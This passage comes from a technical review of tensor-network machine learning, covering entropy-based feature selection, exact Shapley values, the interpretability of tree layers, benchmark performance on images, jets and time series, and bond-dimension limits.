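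The reasoning about zero entropy holds only if the tensor includes the label index. Suppose the weights for one class multiply a shared factor by 1 if a certain pixel is white and 0 if it is black, and the weights for the other class do the reverse. Within each class, the pixel separates from the rest of the tensor and has zero entropy, even though it alone determines the class. When the two classes form one tensor with a label index, the pixel's entropy is ln 2. If the pixel's entropy is zero in this combined tensor, the pixel multiplies every class by the same factor, which cancels when the classes are compared.

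The eight inputs that ranked highest were the three measurements of the muon, the three of the kaon, the charge of the pion and the total charge. A new tree trained on only these eight classified 62.8% of jets correctly when it had to classify every jet, compared with 63.5% for the tree trained on all sixteen. A tree trained on the other eight reached about 52%, barely better than guessing. A slower, independent analysis of which particles mattered gave the same result.

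This is the best evidence among these studies that the readings can identify which inputs a classifier needs. It doesn't show that they are better than simpler methods, because Felser and colleagues did not compare their selection with a simpler one, such as the eight inputs most strongly correlated with the label. Physicists were also already using the muon's charge to classify these jets.

Felser and colleagues tested the singular values in a similar way. They trained the tree with a bond dimension of 200 and then truncated it to 5 without retraining. This cut the number of parameters from 51,501 to 303 and the time per prediction from 345 to 37 microseconds. They put the loss of accuracy at about 0.03%, but their table shows a fall from 70.27% to 69.84% with abstentions and from 63.45% to 62.01% without. Even so, nearly everything the tree used for this task was in the few directions with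 the largest singular values on each bond. Araz and Spannowsky (2021), in *Quantum-inspired event reconstruction with Tensor Networks*, likewise used entanglement entropy to reduce the number of features and the size of a chain trained on collision data, without losing performance.

### When the input encoding changes the entropy

In *Explainable Natural Language Processing with Matrix Product States*, Tangpanitanon, Mangkang and colleagues (2021) measured the entropy of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model reads one word at a time, multiplying its current state by one matrix and the word's vector by another, then multiplying the two results element by element. This recurrent network is exactly equivalent to a matrix product state with the same tensor at every site, so its entropy measures how strongly the weights tie the first half of a review to the second.

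Tangpanitanon and colleagues trained their model on 40,000 reviews, each cut to 50 words, and tested it on 10,000. With fixed word vectors of length four, test accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.3% as the state grew from 1 number to about 20, then levelled off. The entropy levelled off at about the same size, at 2.53 bits, well below the 4.3 bits that a bond of dimension 20 allows. They conclude that the entropy indicates the smallest model worth using.

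The match is useful for choosing a size, but a state of one number already gave 84.7% accuracy, and carrying more information from word to word added only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the accuracy probably came from the word vectors, which Tangpanitanon and colleagues had already trained on the same reviews to predict the same labels.

When they trained the word vectors together with the rest of the model, accuracy rose and entropy fell. They interpret this as a trade-off in which better word vectors reduce the need to pass information along the chain. That may be right, but a classifier's entropy also depends on the scale of its input vectors. For example, a model with two inputs that gives equal weight to a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Multiplying both b's by 10 and dividing the second weight by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every input but lowers the entropy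 to about 0.001.

Canonical form doesn't remove this freedom, because the change happens at the inputs and not on a bond. In a Born machine with orthonormal features, probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the scale. A classifier with trainable input vectors has no such constraint, so comparing its entropy before and after the vectors change can be misleading.

### Stable readings from brain scans

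*A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* gives a different argument for entropy, that it changes less than other measures when the data change. The data were brain scans of 383 adults, of whom 128 had schizophrenia, 128 had bipolar disorder and 127 had neither. The researchers trained a chain with 30 inputs, each describing the grey matter in one brain region, to tell patients from the control group, and repeated the training with 15 random splits of the data.

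The chain's median accuracy for bipolar disorder was 65%, against 59% for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. For schizophrenia, the chain's median was 67% and XGBoost's was 71%. The chain's figures come from its best sweep in each run, which favours the chain if the researchers used the test data to choose that sweep.

Across the 15 runs, the single-site entropies varied less than the Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. But the entropies came from the chain and the Shapley values from XGBoost, so the difference in stability could come from the measures, the models, or both. The entropies were also large for every region, and because two-component feature vectors limit them to at most ln 2, they had little room to vary. A tensor of random numbers with 30 indices would have similarly high and stable entropies. Measuring the entropies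 in an untrained chain, or in one trained on shuffled labels, would show how much of the stability comes from learning.

The researchers also built a network of brain regions from the correlations inside the trained chain. Its most central regions included Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound, and parts of the insula and the frontal lobe. Their centrality was more stable than the Shapley values. All five regions relevant to bipolar disorder were among the twelve relevant to schizophrenia, which is one of the main findings. This overlap comes from Boruta rather than from the tensors. Boruta is a separate feature-selection method that chose the regions before the chain was trained.

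### Exact Shapley values

A fairer comparison would use Shapley values computed from the chain itself, which is possible without sampling. For an input with n features, choose a set S of features and keep their values. Draw the remaining features from a background distribution, and let V(S) be the model's average output. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = the sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S and i) − V(S)].

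The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. With n features, there are 2^(n−1) sets of already known features to consider, or about 540 million for 30 features.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* turns this sum into a contraction. The model is one chain and the background distribution is another. A third chain supplies the weights in the formula, and its bond dimension of n² is enough to record which feature is being explained and how many features are in S so far. At each site, a small tensor passes on the feature's actual value or a random one, depending on whether the feature is in S. Together these form one chain, and contracting it sums over all the sets at once.

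The work describes the running time for chains as "polylogarithmic", meaning that it grows like a power of the logarithm of n when a polynomial number of processors work in parallel. The processors multiply neighbouring tensors in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, so a chain of 784 tensors takes ten rounds. On a single processor the time is polynomial, which is much better than 2^(n−1) but can still be long. For 784 pixels, n² is about 615,000, although most entries of the third chain are zero.

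For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which has no known efficient method. Tree tensor networks can be contracted efficiently, so a similar construction may well work for them, but the work leaves this to future research.

The result also covers decision trees, linear models and some recurrent networks, because each can be rewritten as a chain. For neural networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, the calculation is hard even with one hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the layer width is fixed.

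Exact Shapley values can still show little about how a model works. The parity chain, for example, outputs 1 for strings with an even number of ones. If the background is random strings, the average output is ½ as long as any bit is unknown. Only the last bit to become known changes the average, and each of the n bits comes last in 1/n of the possible orders. For any even string of 20 bits, every bit therefore gets a Shapley value of exactly 1/40. These values are the same for all even strings and don't reveal the rule, which a person can read directly from the two states of the bond.

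The values also depend on how the model handles unusual inputs. Drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones can produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as the top half of one digit above the bottom half of another. A classifier's weights may be almost arbitrary for such images.

Tensor networks can also help explain other kinds of models. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025), Heidari, Rabusseau and colleagues fit a tensor network to the behaviour of another model and compute Shapley values from that surrogate. They give every feature the same weight t, which interpolates between leaving the feature out and including it. The surrogate's output is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients group the feature sets S by size. Evaluating the polynomial at enough values of t determines the coefficients, so the number of evaluations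 grows in proportion to the number of features n instead of 2^n. On standard regression data, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling methods of similar accuracy.

The Shapley values are exact for the surrogate, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the surrogate matches it. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which applies the idea to models that take graphs as input, proves that the surrogate's error bounds the error in the Shapley values. The relevant error is on inputs with some features left out, so a surrogate that matches the original model only on complete inputs can still give wrong values.

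## Do the coarse-graining layers show what the model has learned?

Exact probabilities, entropies and Shapley values are available for chains as well as trees. Supporters of trees and MERA also claim that, because these networks merge their inputs in explicit steps, a person can follow the steps and see what the model learned at each scale. Valverde and colleagues write that such networks extract features in a "structured and traceable manner", and cite Stoudenmire's tree as the example. But Stoudenmire left open whether the layers learn a hierarchy of features, and suggested that future work analyse them to find out.

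### The case for readable layers

Stoudenmire thought a trained tree might be easy to analyse because each isometry only rotates its inputs and drops some directions. With a cutoff of 10⁻³, each isometry loses less than 0.1% of the average squared length of the feature vectors. Reducing 784 pixels to two indices takes 782 isometries, so the cutoff alone guarantees only that the total loss is below about 78%. Comparing the average squared lengths before and after the reduction gives the actual loss.

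Each bond also has a known set of inputs below it. After k layers of a binary tree, a bond covers a block of 2^k pixels and is the only connection between that block and the rest of the network, so everything the model uses about those pixels passes through one short vector. In MERA, disentanglers make the blocks overlap. A site depends on four pixels after one layer, ten after two, and 3 · 2^k − 2 after k layers, which approaches three times as many as in a tree as k grows. The inputs below a MERA bond are still known, but other bonds carry information about some of the same pixels.

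A person can tell from the coarse-graining layers where information goes and how much of it disappears, but not what the remaining numbers mean. With the feature map (1, x), each number on a bond above 16 pixels is a polynomial with 2^16 = 65,536 coefficients, one for every subset of the pixels. A person can compute any of these coefficients exactly but can't read them all. Canonical form can remove the gauge freedom in the choice of axes, but it doesn't make the axes meaningful.

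### Variance against relevance

Stoudenmire's algorithm keeps roughly the directions in which the images vary most, but a direction with little variance can still be essential to the task.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels are both black in 98% of images, only the left one is white in 1%, and only the right one is white in the other 1%. The task is to tell the two rare cases apart. With the cosine and sine map, the eigenvalues are 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. A cutoff of 3% keeps one direction. The truncation error is only 2%, but both rare cases become 0 along that direction, so no later layer can distinguish them.

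The algorithm can also keep far more directions than the task requires. Suppose the data are strings of random bits, labelled by whether the number of ones is even. Every pair of bits has four equal eigenvalues, so the first layer can't drop any directions, and the bond dimension grows from 4 to 16 to 256 over three layers. A tree built for this task needs a bond dimension of only 2, because only the parity of each block affects the label. The layers built from the data correctly show that the bits are independent, but they contain no information about the parity rule.

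Stoudenmire's remedy is to mix a rough solution of the task into the covariance matrix, and how well this works depends on the quality of that solution. For parity, the best linear classifier outputs ½ for every string, so it doesn't help identify the direction that matters.

Training every tensor on the labels avoids this mismatch between variance and relevance. But the isometries can then no longer be described as the directions in which the data vary most, and interpreting them requires working out what they select instead.

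### Attempts to examine the layers

Liu and colleagues appear to have made the closest published attempt to examine the layers, a few months before Stoudenmire's suggestion. They plotted the output of each layer of a trained tree for 1,000 images of horses and 1,000 of planes. They used t-SNE, a method designed to keep nearby points together when it maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. The two classes moved apart from layer to layer and formed two separate curves after the top layer.

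The plots show where in the tree the classes become easy to separate, but not which features separate them. Training a tree to tell horses from planes also makes some separation inevitable. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images per class, so if the plots used the same images, part of the separation may come from memorisation.

They also measured the overlap between the weight tensors for different digits. The overlap between 4 and 9 was large compared with other pairs, at about 0.14, and the accuracy at telling these two digits apart was relatively low, at about 95%. This makes sense, since the two digits look alike. But the comparison uses whole tensors, so it doesn't show at which scale they are alike.

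Wall and D'Aguanno call the layers of their tree "levels of scale" and regard the connection with renormalization as a key feature for interpretation. However, they interpret the correlation between pixels in the final weights, not the output of separate layers.

### Trees that learn their own shape

In all of these models, a person decided which inputs to merge, so the grouping reflects the designer's assumptions. The best evidence that a tree's structure can be informative comes from algorithms that choose the grouping themselves.

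Harada, Okubo and Kawashima (2024), in *Tensor tree learns hidden relational structures in data to construct generative models*, train a tree-shaped Born machine that can rearrange its own branches. The algorithm picks a bond and merges the tensors at its two ends into one tensor with four legs, A, B, C and D. It can split this tensor again in three ways: AB from CD, AC from BD, or AD from BC. It briefly trains each version, estimates the mutual information between the inputs on the two sides of the new bond, and keeps the version with the least mutual information. Then it moves to a neighbouring bond. For example, if A always equals C and B always equals D, but the two pairs are independent, then splitting AC from BD gives zero mutual information, while the other two splits give 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

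*Plastic Tensor Networks for Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Akamatsu, Harada and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with one whose tensors have no negative entries and give probabilities without squaring. It also tested a hybrid that finds a tree with the Born machine and then retrains it with non-negative tensors.

In *Hierarchical Search of Tree Tensor Networks for High-Dimensional Data*, Guo, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) present HiST, an algorithm that searches for the tree that stores simulation data using the fewest numbers. HiST can also split one index into several. In two simulations of heat radiation, the input combined horizontal and vertical position into a single index.

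| Study and data | Known structure | How often recovered | Baseline for the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada: three networks of two-valued variables | Links between variables | All three, from random starting trees (no count of runs) | None |
| Harada: daily moves of 436 stocks | 11 business sectors | Most sectors roughly, utilities every time | None |
| Akamatsu: bitwise AND of two 16-bit strings | 16 groups of three bits | By all three methods (no count of runs) | Ward clustering succeeds |
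| Akamatsu: bitwise XOR of two 16-bit strings | 16 groups of three bits | By the Born machine and the hybrid, not reliably by non-negative tensors alone | Ward clustering fails |
| Akamatsu: 16 variables from a hidden tree | The hidden tree | 10 of 10 runs with each method | None |
| Akamatsu: one gene in 16 carnivores | Accepted family tree | Mostly, with similar trees in 10 runs | Ward clustering does about as well |
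| Guo: two radiation simulations | Horizontal and vertical axes | Always | Fixed chains and random choices, compared by compression |

The XOR result is the most impressive. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1, so any two of the three bits in a group look independent. Ward clustering, a standard method that groups items by the distances between them, therefore can't detect these groups. The tree algorithm found them from 1,000 examples. One of Harada and colleagues' three networks also contained an XOR.

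The other results are less distinctive. In the hidden tree, each variable copied the one above it with probability 0.8. Variables on nearby branches were therefore clearly correlated, and an ordinary clustering method might have found the same tree. On the carnivore gene, the best tree placed the red panda too close to the bears, while Ward clustering placed it correctly but separated the small cats from the big ones.

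HiST probably didn't recover the axes by luck, since an index for a 500 × 500 grid can be split in two at 33 places. At one time step, HiST made the solver's data 4,590 times smaller, compared with 5.8 times for a fixed chain. But Guo and colleagues judge trees only by compression, and the best tree changed as the radiation spread. In a separate test on fluid simulations, using a tree found for one data set on another changed the compression by only about 1 or 2%. They conclude that the data sets share a structure. Another possibility is that many different trees compress such data equally well, in which case we can learn little about the data from the one HiST picks.

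### Grouping is not computation

A tree shows which variables belong together, but not what the model computes about them. The correct tree has 16 separate groups of three bits for both AND and XOR, so one has to look at the tensors to tell which operation the data follow. The tensors for one group should give equal probability to 000, 011, 101 and 110 for XOR, and to 000, 010, 100 and 111 for AND, and a person can read the rule from either list.

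What a model has learned is easiest to see when its tensors are non-negative, with entries that are probability weights. Akamatsu and colleagues converted their trees into hidden Markov models, in which each branching point is a hidden variable. For the 16 variables from a hidden tree, the probabilities they recovered clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, matching the 0.8 chance of copying a value and the 0.2 chance of flipping it in the process that generated the data. In this case, the trained tensors showed both how the variables were grouped and what the model computed.

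Models with non-negative tensors generally fitted the data less well than the Born machine, though. They could also take more than 100 times as long to train on random data with a bond dimension of 10, but took less than twice as long on the gene data with a bond dimension of 4. Converting a trained Born machine into a single layer of probabilities squares its bond dimension and may still leave negative entries, so Akamatsu and colleagues don't consider this conversion a practical way to get an interpretable model.

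Even the grouping may not be unique. If four bits are always equal, all three ways of pairing them give the same mutual information, ln 2, and a bond of dimension 2 is enough for each, so an algorithm's choice among them is arbitrary. Cohen (2026), in *Learning the topology of tree tensor networks with optimal copy complexity*, proves when a quantum state determines its tree. For binary trees, every wrong merger of two blocks must produce a block whose connection to the rest does not fit, even approximately, on a bond of the allowed size. Cohen also notes that existing methods for choosing a tree, including those based on mutual information, are not guaranteed to find the right one. Checking a similar condition on a trained Born machine could show which of its groups to trust.

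The stock data suggest that this matters in practice. Stocks from the same sector tended to form their own branch, but how these branches were arranged depended on the random starting tree. The small groups were therefore informative, but the larger ones, which should correspond to the coarsest scales, were not.

A learned tree may not have a definite top. In a Born machine, one can move the orthogonality centre to any bond and treat that bond as the top without changing any probability. A classifier has a more natural top, the tensor with the label index.

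### Scale away from a lattice

In a crystal, neighbouring atoms are the same distance apart and interact in the same way everywhere. A block of eight atoms therefore has a definite size, and the same coarse-graining rule applies to every block. Many different materials also look alike at large scales, where a few parameters describe them all. Wall and D'Aguanno compare this to classification, which also reduces many inputs to a few relevant variables.

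Images fit this analogy only partly. Pixels are evenly spaced, but an object covers more of them when the camera is closer, so a given layer does not correspond to a fixed kind of feature. The number of relevant variables also need not shrink towards higher layers. In Stoudenmire's tree for MNIST, the bond dimensions grew towards the top.

The columns of a table have no distances between them, so in a tree over age, income and blood pressure, the layer number only counts mergers. Wall and D'Aguanno's smartphone data have a time axis, but the first layer still merged two kinds of measurement rather than two points in time.

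Text has an order, but its structure does not follow fixed positions. A binary tree merges words 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on. Adding one word at the beginning changes every pair, even if the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning.

An algorithm can choose an order for the features in a table. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023) argues that data suit networks with local connections exactly when the features have low entanglement across certain standard ways of dividing them. Rearranging the features to lower this entanglement improved the accuracy of several common networks. After such a rearrangement, features near each other are strongly dependent, and higher layers join groups that depend on each other more weakly. This scale of dependence can be useful to know, but it is a different kind of scale from length or time.

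### How to test the claim

Valverde and colleagues point to a lack of standard measures of interpretability and a lack of validation on complex real-world models. They also describe tensor networks as among the few architectures that combine efficiency, interpretability and privacy, but this is hard to establish without a way to measure interpretability. Most researchers have devised their own checks, such as whether a plot separates the classes or whether a tree matches known groups.

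A fair test would use data with known intermediate quantities at every scale, such as images made by combining strokes into shapes and shapes into scenes. Someone who did not know these quantities would study the trained tensors and write down what specific directions on the bonds represent. Other people would then use this description to predict how removing one of those directions changes the output for new images. Trees suit this experiment because one can remove a direction from a bond and recompute the output exactly. Akamatsu and colleagues' hidden tree comes closest to this test, but it had only 16 inputs and binary hidden variables.

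The claim is that tensor layers are easier to understand, so the comparison should include a convolutional network of similar accuracy, studied for the same number of hours. A tree with random isometries would show how much of the description comes from the fixed grouping alone. Training from several starting points would show whether the description holds across runs. The score should also penalise long descriptions, because a complete list of tensor entries predicts the output perfectly without helping anyone understand the model.

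## How well do these models perform, and what limits them?

On small images, native tensor networks (those built as tensor networks from the start) score within a few percentage points of ordinary neural networks. Tests on larger problems are rare, and the most successful one used a design very different from the chains and trees described so far.

### Digits and clothes

Most comparisons use MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *Supervised Learning with Projected Entangled Pair States* uses a 14 × 14 grid of tensors, one for each 2 × 2 patch of pixels, with and without a convolutional layer in front. In *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators*, Žunkovič (2022) stacked layers whose exponentially large weight matrices are represented as chains of small tensors. In *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, Nie (2025) built a deep network out of multiplications and also listed scores for older models.

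| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 98.80% | 89.70% | Nie |
| Chain (a different model for each data set) | 99.03% | 88.0% | *Projected Entangled Pair States* |
| Grid | 97.02% | 88.3% | *Projected Entangled Pair States* |
| Convolutional layer, then grid | 99.31% | 91.2% | *Projected Entangled Pair States* |
| Chain with residual connections and ReLU | 99.07% | 91.42% | Nie |
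| Deep tensor network | 99.51% | 91.7% | Žunkovič |
| Deep tree tensor network | 99.30% | 92.36% | Nie |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | – | 88.3% | *Projected Entangled Pair States* |
| Convolutional layer, then the same network | – | 91.0% | *Projected Entangled Pair States* |
| GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network | – | 93.7% | *Projected Entangled Pair States* |

The two chains differ by 1.7 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, so a small gap between architectures is weak evidence that one is better. Two of the tensor networks that score above 91% also use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so they are hybrids of tensor networks and neural networks.

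Convolution affected accuracy more than the choice between the grid and the neural network did. On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional layer raised the grid's accuracy by 2.9 points and the neural network's by 2.7, and with the same features the two models scored almost the same. The grid needed fewer parameters but much more computation. On MNIST, a grid with bond dimension 3 and about 219,000 parameters nearly matched the neural network, which had 795,000.

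The grid had enough capacity to fit the MNIST training images but generalised less well than a chain with a bond dimension of 120. With bond dimension 3, the grid classified 99.99% of the training images correctly, yet its best test accuracy at any bond dimension was 97.02%. Chen and Barthel's unrestricted trees had the same problem.

High scores on these data sets are also weak evidence that a model can capture dependence between distant parts of an image, because a model with no connections between small blocks of the image can score well too. *Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification* (2020) describes a model that computes one number per block for each class and multiplies the numbers together, with no bonds between blocks. Even with blocks of only 2 × 2 pixels, the model reached nearly 100% training accuracy on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a model of this kind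 levelled off at about 87% test accuracy, one point below a chain.

### Larger images

ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. Nie reports being the first to apply a tensor network to a benchmark of this size. Each block of Nie's network computes two linear maps of its input, multiplies the results entry by entry, applies another linear map and adds the original input back. The maps include convolutions. Some versions also use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a block according to their spread.

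| Model | Parameters | Operations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep tree tensor network, small | 12.3 million | 4.1 billion | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 25.0 million | 4.1 billion | 77.2% |
| Deep tree, small, with layer normalisation | 12.3 million | 4.1 billion | 79.4% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 24.0 million | 5.0 billion | 81.2% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 29.0 million | 4.5 billion | 81.3% |
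| Deep tree, large, with layer normalisation | 35.9 million | 12.3 billion | 82.4% |

The small version without normalisation matched ResNet-50 with half the parameters and the same amount of computation, which is a strong result for a model that uses only addition and multiplication. It scored 2.2 points lower than the small version with normalisation. The large version beat both transformers by about a point, but it needed more than twice as much computation, and it is no longer a tensor network because it uses layer normalisation.

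On CIFAR-10, with all ten classes in colour, the version of Nie's network with layer normalisation scored 95.0%, against 94.4% for ResNet-18. The largest vision models have passed 90% on ImageNet since 2021, usually after pretraining on hundreds of millions of other images. Nie lacked the computing power to try this.

This network is a tree, but a different kind from Stoudenmire's. Every block doubles the number of factors that the network can multiply together, so the small version, with 44 blocks, unfolds into a binary tree with 2^44 (about 18 trillion) leaves. These leaves are identical, and each holds features of the whole image. In Stoudenmire's tree, each pixel appears once, in its own leaf. Nie's result therefore doesn't show that a tree like Stoudenmire's could handle ImageNet.

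Tensor networks have no comparable result in language. The successes that Valverde and colleagues list come mostly from tensorized parts of ordinary networks. One group shrank the table of word vectors in a film-review classifier by a factor of 441 and gained one point of accuracy. Tangpanitanon and colleagues' chain model for film reviews is itself a tensor network, but most of its accuracy probably came from the word vectors. Valverde and colleagues consider the existing comparisons with leading vision and language models insufficient to judge how competitive tensor networks are.

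### Time series and particle jets

Tensor networks are most competitive on small data sets and where decisions have to be very fast. Moore and colleagues tested their Born machine for time series on data about heartbeats, electricity demand and the brightness of stars. On the first two, its accuracy was close to that of InceptionTime, a deep neural network, and HIVE-COTE, a large ensemble of classifiers. On the star data it scored 88.7%, against 91.3% and 95.9% for the other two models.

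The chain was better at filling in missing stretches. On heartbeats and electricity demand, it had a lower error than four other methods, two of them neural networks, for nearly every gap length. The results for stars were mixed. A method based on matrix factorisation did better on one type of star, and copying the most similar training example did about as well as the chain on another.

The classification tasks had only 67 to 321 training series, which may have limited the neural networks' performance. Another experiment suggests that the chain works partly by storing a compressed version of its training examples. Moore and colleagues trained it on noisy waves that started at one of eight points in their cycle, then tested it on waves that started in between. Its error was lowest near the eight training points and rose between them. Copying the most similar training example produced the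 same pattern with larger errors.

Models that filter particle collisions must be fast as well as accurate. Protons at the Large Hadron Collider cross 40 million times a second, and after an upgrade the first stage of filtering will have 12.5 microseconds to select which collisions to keep. In *Towards Tensor Network Models for Low-Latency Jet Tagging on FPGAs*, Coppi, Puljak and colleagues (2026) trained chains and trees with bond dimensions of up to 10 to sort simulated jets into five types. Each input gave one particle's momentum, share of the jet's energy and distance from the jet's centre. They then prepared designs for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task.

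| Particles per jet | Chain: parameters, accuracy, delay | Tree: parameters, accuracy, delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,678, 66.1%, 236 ns | 4,460, 65.3%, 92 ns |
| 16 | 12,278, 72.0%, 432 ns | 10,420, 72.5%, 124 ns |
| 32 | 23,478, 74.8%, 708 ns | 22,340, 77.1%, 156 ns |

All six models are well within the time limit. Doubling the number of particles adds one layer to the tree, which takes 32 nanoseconds, but it lengthens every path through the chain. Part of the difference in delay comes from the tools, because the chain's design used three clock cycles for each multiplication and the tree's used one. The delays exclude the conversion of measurements into feature vectors, which Coppi and colleagues assumed would happen outside the chip.

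The trees also lost little accuracy when their numbers were limited to six binary digits after the point, and at that precision they no longer needed any of the chip's dedicated multipliers. Coppi and colleagues call the accuracy competitive with neural networks and close to that of the best transformers for the task. They report no figures for those models, so their results show that tensor networks are fast enough, but not that they are more accurate than a neural network of the same speed.

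### How much a set of bonds can carry

Divide the inputs of any tensor network into two groups. Contracting all the tensors on one side gives a matrix L, contracting all those on the other side gives a matrix R, and W = LR. The index that L and R share runs over every combination of values on the bonds that cross the cut. The rank of a matrix, its number of nonzero singular values, can't exceed the size of that shared index. If k bonds cross the cut, then

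rank of W ≤ χ₁ × χ₂ × … × χ_k.

Cutting a chain in two crosses one bond, as does separating a branch from a tree. The dimension of that bond limits the entanglement the model can represent between the two parts, whatever the training method or hardware.

Let W be a function of 28 × 28 black-and-white images that is 1 when all the rows are identical and 0 otherwise. A chain that reads the pixels row by row needs a bond dimension of 2^28, or about 268 million, to represent W exactly. After the first row it has seen one of 2^28 patterns, and no two can share a state because each allows a different continuation. Truncation doesn't help, because all the singular values are equal. A bond of dimension 1,000 would keep less than 0.0004% of the sum of their squares.

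Reading the same images column by column makes the problem easy. If all the rows are identical, every column has a single colour. The chain only has to store the current column's colour, which takes a bond dimension of 2, and can discard it at the end of the column.

Coppi and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their jets. Their early model gave each particle's momentum and distance separate neighbouring sites. After training, the quantum mutual information between sites formed a chessboard pattern, with links across the whole chain. This pattern led them to put all the momenta first and all the distances second. The new order weakened the long-range links, and they report that a smaller bond dimension was then enough.

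Sometimes no simple reordering of the pixels keeps the bond dimension small. Han and colleagues' bars-and-stripes images needed a bond dimension of 15 at 4 × 4 pixels, which is 2⁴ − 1. The same formula gives 2^28 − 1 at 28 × 28. Reading the pixels by column instead of by row does not help, because the stripes then require the large bond dimension that the bars required before. A grid of tensors can represent these images with a bond dimension of at most 5, because its bonds run in both directions and 28 of them cross the middle of the image.

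### Do real data exceed the limit?

*Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (Convy, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) connects this limit to measurable properties of data. The argument applies to a Born machine whose feature map assigns perpendicular vectors to different input values, such as black and white pixels. The entropy across a cut then limits the classical mutual information between the two sides, just as it does for a single feature. So if the model reproduces the data exactly, the mutual information in the data sets a minimum size for the bonds.

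Mutual information is hard to estimate in images with hundreds of pixels. Convy and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish real images from fakes that combined the inner square of one image with the surroundings of another. The more strongly the inner square and its surroundings are related, the easier the fakes are to spot. They estimated the mutual information by averaging, over real images, the logarithm of the network's odds that an image is real. They checked the method on artificial data with 784 variables and known mutual information.

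The first method considered was to add up the feature tensors of N training images and compute the entropy of the sum. But the features of different images are nearly perpendicular, so this entropy levels off at about ln N, or 11 for 60,000 images, whatever the images contain.

On Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs, Convy and colleagues found clear evidence that the mutual information between a square patch of an image and its surroundings grows with the length of the patch's boundary, not with the number of pixels inside. Physicists call this a boundary law or area law. *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* (2021) reports similar scaling for simple images such as MNIST digits. According to the same paper, the mutual information may grow faster in more general images, in which case tensor networks would not scale well to large ones.

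Chains scale as badly as trees even under a boundary law. Suppose each pair of neighbouring pixels across the middle of an image contributes 0.5 to the mutual information between the top and bottom halves. A 28 × 28 image then needs an entropy of 14, so a chain that reads row by row needs a bond dimension of at least e^14, or about 1.2 million. At ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 pixels, it needs at least e^112, or about 10^48. In a grid, a bond dimension of 2 is enough to carry the required entropy at either size, because the number of bonds across the middle grows with the image. This is why Convy and colleagues suggest grids for images.

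Text is even harder for a chain. A Born machine with a bond dimension of 1,024 can carry at most 10 bits between the first half of a book and the second. If the first half gives a character one of 1,024 equally likely names and the second half repeats it, that name uses all 10 bits. A second, independent name raises the required bond dimension to more than a million. A transformer avoids this bottleneck by keeping a set of numbers for every earlier word in its context.

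Measurements also suggest that real text has long-range dependence. In 2017, Lin and Tegmark found that the mutual information between two characters falls roughly as a power of the distance between them, whereas in a chain with the same tensor at every site it typically falls exponentially. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that the mutual information between neighbouring blocks of text grows as a power of their length. If that growth continues, a chain would eventually need a larger bond dimension to model longer texts.

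These limits apply to models of the data, and a classifier may need much less, as the chains trained on MNIST showed.

A classifier can need a much larger bond dimension than the mutual information in its data suggests. For example, suppose the inputs are strings of 20 independent random bits, and the label depends on how many positions i from 1 to 10 have bit i and bit i + 10 both equal to 1. The label is 1 if this count is even and −1 if it is odd. The mutual information between the two halves of the string is zero because the bits are independent. However, the table of labels, with a row for each first half and a column for each second half, has full rank, so a tensor chain that keeps the bits in order needs a bond dimension of 2^10 = 1,024. Placing the bits of each pair next to each other reduces the required bond dimension to 2.

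### Using an input more than once

The rank limit assumes that each input enters the network once. If several chains take the same image as input and the model multiplies their outputs, the rank of the result can be as large as the product of the chains' ranks, while the number of parameters is only the sum of theirs.

The images with identical rows show how much this can save. Each of the 28 columns can have its own chain, which passes through the entire image row by row but depends only on the pixels in that column. With a bond dimension of just 2, the chain can store the colour of the column's first pixel and output 0 if a later pixel in the column differs, or 1 otherwise. The product of all 28 outputs is then 1 if every column has a single colour, which means the rows are identical, and 0 otherwise. Together the chains have about 176,000 parameters, whereas a single chain that takes the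 pixels in the same order needs a bond dimension of 268 million.

Ordinary neural networks routinely reuse their inputs. For example, a convolutional layer with the usual 3 × 3 filters uses most pixels in nine overlapping windows. Valverde and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Levine and colleagues, who showed that convolutional and recurrent networks have equivalent tensor networks whose entropy can grow with the number of inputs in a region, not just with the size of its boundary. They also cite Glasser and colleagues, who proposed tensor networks that copy their inputs to overcome the limits of the usual designs when applied to images.

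All 18 trillion leaves of Nie's network are copies of its input. Nie proves that such a network can be rewritten as an ordinary tensor network with finite bonds, in which each input appears once. But the feature map must then contain every power of each input up to the 2^44th, so each feature vector has about 18 trillion entries. The equivalence therefore has no practical use for a network of that depth.

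Reusing inputs also reduces interpretability. A Born machine's exact probabilities require summing over unknown pixels, and if 28 chains share a pixel, the sum couples all of them. Summing over all the pixels row by row merges the chains into one, whose bond dimension is again 2^28. Summing column by column avoids this problem here, but in general no efficient order exists. A model that reuses its inputs freely can avoid the rank limit, but it usually loses the exact marginals, conditional probabilities and entropies that make chains and trees attractive.

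### Training and hardware

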